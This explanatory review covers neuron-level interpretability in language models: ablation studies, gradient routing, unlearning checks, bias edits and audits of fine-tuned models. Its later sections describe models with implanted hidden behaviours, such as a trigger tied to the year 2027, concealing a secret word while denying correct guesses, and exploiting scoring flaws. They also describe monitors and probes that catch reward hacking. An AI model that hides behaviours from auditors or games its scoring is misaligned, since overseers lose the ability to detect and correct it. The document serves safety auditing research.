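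The random control rules out the idea that any damage of this size would have the same effect, but setting the top units to zero could still break the model for reasons unrelated to language. The top units may include some of the few residual stream entries that are far larger than the rest and that every later layer reads. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its own experiments, where ablation raised perplexity enormously. It recommends removing different amounts and comparing groups of units that do equal damage to the model's general language ability. The last row of the table in the invented biology example provides such a comparison.

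In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a language network in another way, by finding circuits of whole attention heads and MLP layers for ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks tested the form of language, such as verb agreement, and half tested its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. If a model had one network for grammar and vocabulary, the circuits for the tasks about form should have overlapped heavily, but they overlapped little. These circuits did perform each other's tasks better than they performed the tasks about use. The models therefore seem to have related mechanisms for grammar that are not all in one place.

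Other studies have looked for units involved in particular parts of grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1 per cent of units that responded most to each grammatical phenomenon in seven models. Accuracy fell by 7.61 per cent on average, compared with 1.68 per cent when random units were ablated, but the average fall for a single model ranged from 0.76 to 20.91 per cent. Ablation did not have significantly larger effects on phenomena whose units responded more consistently across sentences.

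*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a larger effect. Switching off 5,228 grammar neurons, 1.1 per cent of the total, changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent for random neurons. However, a word of a different category can still be grammatical. "She was" can continue with "happy" or with "running", so this measure can't distinguish a loss of grammar from a different but correct continuation.

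### School subjects, mathematics and skills

Research on neurons tied to particular tasks began with "skill neurons", which Xiaozhi Wang and colleagues described in 2022. They trained short prompts to adapt models to tasks such as sentiment classification, and found neurons whose activations on those prompts predicted the correct label. Disturbing those neurons lowered accuracy on the task. According to Wang and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2024) have since used gradients to find neurons that selectively affect one task, and Leng and Xiong (2025) have linked the overlap between two tasks' neurons to how well a model generalises from one to the other.

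School subjects are harder to isolate because no single word or answer defines them. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, worked with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which has about 352,000 neurons. They turned each question into a multiple-choice one, so that the model answers with a letter however long the real answer is. Using three prompts per question with the options shuffled, they computed integrated gradients for every neuron. They then multiplied each neuron's score by a factor that penalises neurons which appear for many questions:

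$$\ln\frac{\text{number of questions}}{\text{questions for which the neuron appears} + 1}$$

With 600 questions, a neuron that appears for 5 of them gets a factor of ln(600/6), or 4.6, and one that appears for 149 gets ln(600/150), or 1.4. The method also removed any neuron that appeared for more than 30 per cent of questions. Many of these promoted punctuation, common words or the option letters, and a search using multiple-choice questions would otherwise mistake them for neurons that store knowledge. On average, between 12 and 17 neurons per question remained.

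They tested these neurons on 552 questions from six school subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. The table shows the share of answers that flipped, from right to wrong or the reverse, when they set the neurons to zero. It also shows how many times more the neurons changed the probability of the correct answer on their own question than on unrelated ones:

| Neurons set to zero | Subjects: answers flipped (per cent) | Subjects: ratio | Languages: answers flipped (per cent) | Languages: ratio |
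|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Method of Dai and colleagues, adapted | 3.8 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 1.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 18.2 | 5.6 | 24.8 | 36.0 |

The improvement over random neurons is large, but more than four in five answers about school subjects stayed the same. The neurons for subjects were much less selective than those for languages. Chen and colleagues found that subjects share more neurons with each other than languages do, especially related subjects such as biology and geography. They chose the neurons separately for each question and tested them on that question, so the result does not show that there are "biology neurons" whose removal would damage answers to other biology questions.

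They did run one test on new questions, pooling the neurons for a subject and predicting each answer from the activity of those neurons alone. Accuracy was 96 per cent in biology, 67 in chemistry and 89 in geography, almost the same as asking the model directly (96, 71 and 89). The neurons clearly contain information about the answer, but this test doesn't show whether the model needs them to reach it.

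Attempts to find units for mathematics and social reasoning have been less successful under a stricter test. AlKhamissi and colleagues had also looked for units specialised for demanding reasoning, which they found in only three models, and for understanding other people's beliefs, which they found in only four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search on 16 models with between 3 and 90 billion weights, including five that also process images. It looked for mathematics units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for belief units by comparing stories in which a person believes something false with stories in which a photograph is out of date.

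One study compared the damage from setting the top 1 per cent of units to zero with the damage from zeroing random units or the least active ones. Zeroing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, zeroing the least active units did significantly more damage than zeroing the top ones. On all three tests of reasoning about beliefs, zeroing the units for mathematics did more damage than zeroing the units for beliefs.

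The result for the least active units may arise because entries of the residual stream can be positive or negative. The units with the lowest activations may be strongly negative rather than idle, so setting them to zero would remove a lot of information. That would make them a poor control, but the top units also did no better than random ones. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their examples were too narrow, since hard and easy addition problems differ mainly in the size of the numbers.

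A claim that links neurons to a subject should at least be tested on a second benchmark, but few studies do this. The programming neurons that Wang and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B passed such a test. Ablating neurons chosen on one set of problems also sharply lowered the model's score on another. There seems to be no comparable result for medicine, law or finance.

### Choosing the location during training

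These studies all search a finished model for the places where training happened to put particular knowledge or skills. Designers could instead build models that keep different kinds of knowledge or skill in separate parts. Hanna and colleagues discuss this option for grammar and reasoning, and credit it to Mahowald and colleagues (2024), who hoped it would make models better at reasoning. The leading version for removing knowledge is gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024.

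In gradient routing, the developer labels some of the training text, for example as biology, and reserves a group of weights for it. Training normally updates every weight after each batch of text, but the developer blocks some of these updates so that biology text changes only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero. The developer does not have to search for the biology neurons, because their location was chosen before training.

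In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested a variant called Selective Gradient Masking on a small model that they trained on English Wikipedia. Some labels are always wrong, so a developer who filters biology out of the training data will miss some of it. With such errors in the labels, the variant removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. The removal was also harder to undo than with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. Restoring the biology by further training took seven times as many steps.

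The method may cope with labelling errors because the model can still use the reserved weights for unlabelled biology text. Once those weights predict such text well, the prediction errors are smaller, so training on it changes the rest of the model less. Deleting the reserved weights can still harm the model's performance in neighbouring subjects such as medicine, which need some of the same knowledge. The developer must also choose the subject before training begins, so gradient routing doesn't help with a dangerous subject identified only after training.

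## Neuron reading compared with other methods for the same jobs

A developer who wants to detect hate speech, reduce bias or check that a model has forgotten a subject has alternatives to reading neurons. Testing outputs and rewriting the prompt require no access to the model's internals. Fine-tuning requires examples of the desired behaviour, a probe requires labelled texts, and SAE features require a dictionary trained for that particular model. Neurons come with the model, so reading them requires no extra training or labels, but this is only an advantage if it works about as well as the other methods.

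Most of the searches for bias and for knowledge began with a behaviour and looked for the neurons behind it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead read neurons first, picked those that looked relevant to a safety task, and compared them with the usual tools for that task. They did this work on open-weight models in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

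### Detecting harmful text

Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons. The selection was based on three kinds of information: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automated description of those passages, and a readout from the J-lens. Anthropic released the J-lens in July 2026, and it translates a neuron's output into words that the model becomes more likely to produce.

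The readout can change how a neuron is interpreted. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by the same two researchers, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Its automated description, based only on when it activates, doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector, and a reader who ignored the sign would get the meaning backwards.

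The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, which also need no labels, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even a modest gap between detectors can matter a lot. Suppose that 100 messages in a million are harmful, and that two detectors each catch 90 of them. One wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless messages and the other 0.1 per cent. The first raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flagged messages is harmful. The second raises about 1,000, so about one in twelve is harmful. A company that screens every message will pay for labels to get the second detector.

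SAE features have the same weakness. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on the same concepts, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They measured how often each method ranks a text that contains the concept above one that doesn't, where guessing would score 0.5. Probes and the difference between average activations, which both use labelled examples, scored about 0.94, while SAE features scored about 0.70.

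Neurons are therefore most useful for detection when nobody has labels yet, for example when a new kind of abuse appears and a team needs a rough detector the same day. The team could then use that detector to gather labels and train a better one.

### Steering behaviour

A neuron's output vector is a direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can use it as a ready-made steering vector by adding a multiple of it at every token, whether or not the neuron activates. Shone and Dunlap found that neuron output vectors steer about as well as trained methods.

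Even if neuron methods match trained ones, they may still do worse than prompting, the simplest method. *AxBench* tested whether each method could make a model follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(½ + 1 + 1), or 1.2. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a method cannot score well by filling the text with the concept until it stops making sense.

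Prompting scored about 0.9 on average and the best fine-tuning method about 0.7. SAE features scored under 0.2, lower than one would expect from the publicity they had received.

In one reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separated features that respond to a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output, and found that few do both strongly. Features are usually labelled by the texts that activate them, so choosing by label often picks one that recognises a concept but can't produce it. Dropping features with little effect on the output improved SAE steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with trained methods.

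Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by what they write, a step the early SAE tests left out. Some of the neurons' good performance may therefore come from better selection and not from neurons being better units than features. Testing this would require choosing SAE features in the same way and comparing them with the neurons on the same task.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, which came partly from the *AxBench* team, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors with a new objective and substantially narrowed the gap to prompting. The usual objective trains vectors to predict example text. The new one suppressed concepts equally well on Gemma 2 models and better on the larger Gemma 3 models. Users could write prompts that overrode the developer's written instruction, but the vectors kept working against such prompts because users cannot alter a vector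 that the developer adds inside the model. A neuron's output vector would share this advantage.

### Reducing bias in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared prompting with an internal edit as ways to reduce bias when models decide which job applicants to interview. They varied details that signal race or gender. In a simple version of the test, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. The instruction stopped working when they added details that a real employer would include, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men, in both commercial and open models.

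Their edit works on a direction in the residual stream, not on neurons. The researcher records activations on simple synthetic examples of the two groups and takes the direction that separates their averages. Leaving out a rescaling step, the edit replaces each activation vector $x$ by

$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u + \beta\,u$$

where $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\beta$ is a neutral value. Suppose that male applicants average 3 along $u$ and female applicants average 7. With $\beta$ = 5, every applicant gets a 5, and later layers can no longer tell the groups apart along that line. Setting the value to zero would also remove the difference, but zero is far from anything the later layers normally receive, the same problem that zero ablation has with neurons.

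In the open models, the direction edit brought the gap in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points in every scenario, and usually below 1, while mostly preserving general performance. The neuron edits for bias either removed little of it or did noticeable harm. Nobody seems to have run both kinds of edit on the same hiring test, so the comparison is indirect, but there is good reason to expect removing a direction to work better. It removes what all the neurons and attention layers write along the gender direction, while ablating a few neurons leaves the contributions of the others in place.

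Like ablating gender neurons, the edit also removes legitimate uses of the attribute, such as choosing the right pronoun. A developer can limit the damage by switching the edit on only for screening applications. The edit also doesn't explain where the bias comes from, which is one aim of neuron reading.

Karvonen and Marks found the bias by testing outputs. The bias was clear once the prompts resembled real ones, so their result is more a warning about unrealistic tests than an argument against testing.

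### Checking that knowledge is gone

Unlearning methods try to remove a trained model's knowledge of a dangerous subject while keeping the rest. The usual check is a multiple-choice test on that subject. Shone and Dunlap used a benchmark of 1,987 questions to examine 23 publicly available models that other researchers had treated to forget material about cyberattacks. According to the news site Infobae, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance on the standard test while their general performance held up, as expected from successful unlearning.

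Shone and Dunlap then looked at how the models ranked the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

A model that had lost its knowledge of the subject would rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time on four-option questions, or somewhat more often, because the wording of some questions gives the answer away. "Most" is well above that. The other nine models did better on this check, but that doesn't prove they have forgotten anything, since a further test might find what this one missed. The study also didn't assess whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, as Infobae points out, and that takes much more ability than answering a quiz question.

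Other researchers found the same gap a week later. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that a model can appear to have forgotten something on standard tests but still reveal it when the questions are changed. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of the study's tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

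Both findings apply to any claim of removal, including those based on neurons. A researcher who ablates "biology neurons" and reports a lower quiz score has done what the unlearning developers did, and may have found neurons that the model needs for answering quizzes. A sound check would use at least one kind of test that played no part in designing the edit, and would score only the questions that the model could answer beforehand. Ideally it would also include a comparable model that never saw the subject in training, because that model's score, not 25 per cent, is the right baseline for ignorance. Few developers have such a model, which is one practical reason to decide before training where dangerous knowledge should go, as gradient routing does. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap also suggest separating the information at that stage.

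Anthropic notes that training a model to refuse, and screening its inputs and outputs with classifiers, guards against dangerous answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. These safeguards are useful when the developer runs the model on its own computers. They offer much less protection when anyone can download and alter the weights, and the difference between hidden and deleted knowledge matters most for such models.

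Editing neurons can delete a fact from a model, but it can also leave a plausible false answer in its place. In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts, and removing 15 of them took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons per fact, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account. That is far more than the four or so neurons per fact reported in early work on BERT, though even 273 is only 0.06 per cent of the neurons in a model of that size. The neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact. After the researchers intervened on those that recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. A test that only counts correct answers would record this edit as a success.

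SAE features have a mixed record at the same job. Early attempts to suppress biology knowledge in small Gemma models worked on some questions, but using many features at once caused side effects at least as bad as those of RMU, the existing method for finished models. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) reports better results, reducing a model's ability to answer harmful questions while retaining its performance on harmless ones. This result also concerns only answers to questions, so it needs the stricter check before anyone can conclude that the knowledge is gone.

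### Finding hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models

The case for neuron reading is strongest when an auditor doesn't know what to test for. Output tests reveal a behaviour only if a prompt triggers it. One model in Shone and Dunlap's study would discuss Israeli food only when the year was 2027, and none of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in its answers. Another group of models gave hints about a secret word, but never said it and denied correct guesses.

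新智元 describes the experiment in some detail. Shone and Dunlap collected 68 small add-ons that modify a language model, 63 of them from public sources and five that they trained themselves. Of these, 58 contained a hidden behaviour, such as a false fact, a habit of exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, or an assumption about the user's gender. The other ten were clean. The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which received the files without any information about the training. It audited each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, making 174 audits per set:

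| What the auditor could use | Correct (per cent) | Correct audits (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs only | 40 | 70 |
| Outputs, plus the direction in which fine-tuning changed the model most | 61 | 106 |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75 | 130 |

Using a direction, which doesn't involve reading single neurons, raised the auditor's result from 40 to 61 per cent. Adding neuron readings then raised it to 75 per cent, so the full rise from 40 to 75 should not be credited to neurons. Testing an auditor with outputs and neurons but no direction would show how much the neurons can do alone, since the auditor may well find many of the same behaviours with either tool.

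The percentages cover only the models that had a behaviour to find, so they don't show how often the auditor wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models. Calling every model suspicious would not earn a good score, because the auditor has to name the right behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the verdicts, using the training descriptions. That is reasonable when the answer is known, though a second grader would have been an easy precaution.

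Neurons help in this setting, apparently because fine-tuning reuses neurons whose roles the original training fixed. For example, an add-on that makes a model more likely to talk about food seems to do so by changing how strongly existing food neurons activate, and an auditor can read those neurons from the base model.

The models may also have been easier to audit than real ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow subject biases its activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. They measured how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding this difference back as a steering vector made the model write text resembling the fine-tuning data. When they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the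 traces largely disappeared. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If so, models with one implanted quirk would be a poor guide to a commercial model that picked up a bad habit during months of varied training. A fair test of the neuron-equipped auditor would include models fine-tuned on such mixtures.

### What developers and auditors use

The best-documented use of interpretability in a real audit involved a different tool. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model learns to turn a residual-stream vector $h$ into a short text. A second, truncated copy learns to turn the text back into a vector $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$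 close to $h$, and researchers measure success by the share of variation that survives the round trip:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text is no more use than always guessing the average. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

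Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. The texts suggested that slight and misleading cues had made the model fixate on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. One of the prompts contained the word "vodka", but replacing it with "champagne" made no difference. The texts led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. This is more useful than a list of neurons to ablate, because a developer can correct the data. In an automated test, agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, even when they had no access to the training data.

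The explanations contain errors. For a passage about a royal dynasty, an explanation may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims are usually right about the theme, and that claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Their causal check also had mixed results. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of how the model planned a rhyme, then steered the model with the difference between the vectors reconstructed from the two versions. This changed the rhyme only about half the time. The method also needs two additional networks on the scale of the model under study, while reading neurons needs none.

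Probes are the usual choice for monitoring at scale. Checking each conversation with a second language model can double the cost of running the first, but a probe uses activations the model has already computed. In January 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published very similar designs for probes ready for everyday use, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic already runs probes that flag trouble before an answer reaches the user (Booth, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*). Goodfire, the company behind the strongest recent claims about readable neurons, also used probes to catch models cheating on tasks. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found a direction associated with cheating from simple made-up code examples. Goodfire's probes caught cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had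 missed.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved the same way. For years its main aim was to take models apart into readable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), from December, emphasises work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of bad behaviour and monitoring activations directly. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

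A strong model could also read the weights themselves. In work at MIT, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired small networks this way. A full-sized model has too many weights for this to be done in full. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion, which would take 24 billion tokens to write out at three tokens each, so the model reading them would need some way to choose which weights to look at. Neuron descriptions might help it choose, but the repair of small networks is not evidence that they would.

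Shone and Dunlap tested public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones, and the neuron studies of bias and pruning edited research copies. None of these studies reports a developer changing a released model because of findings about its neurons.
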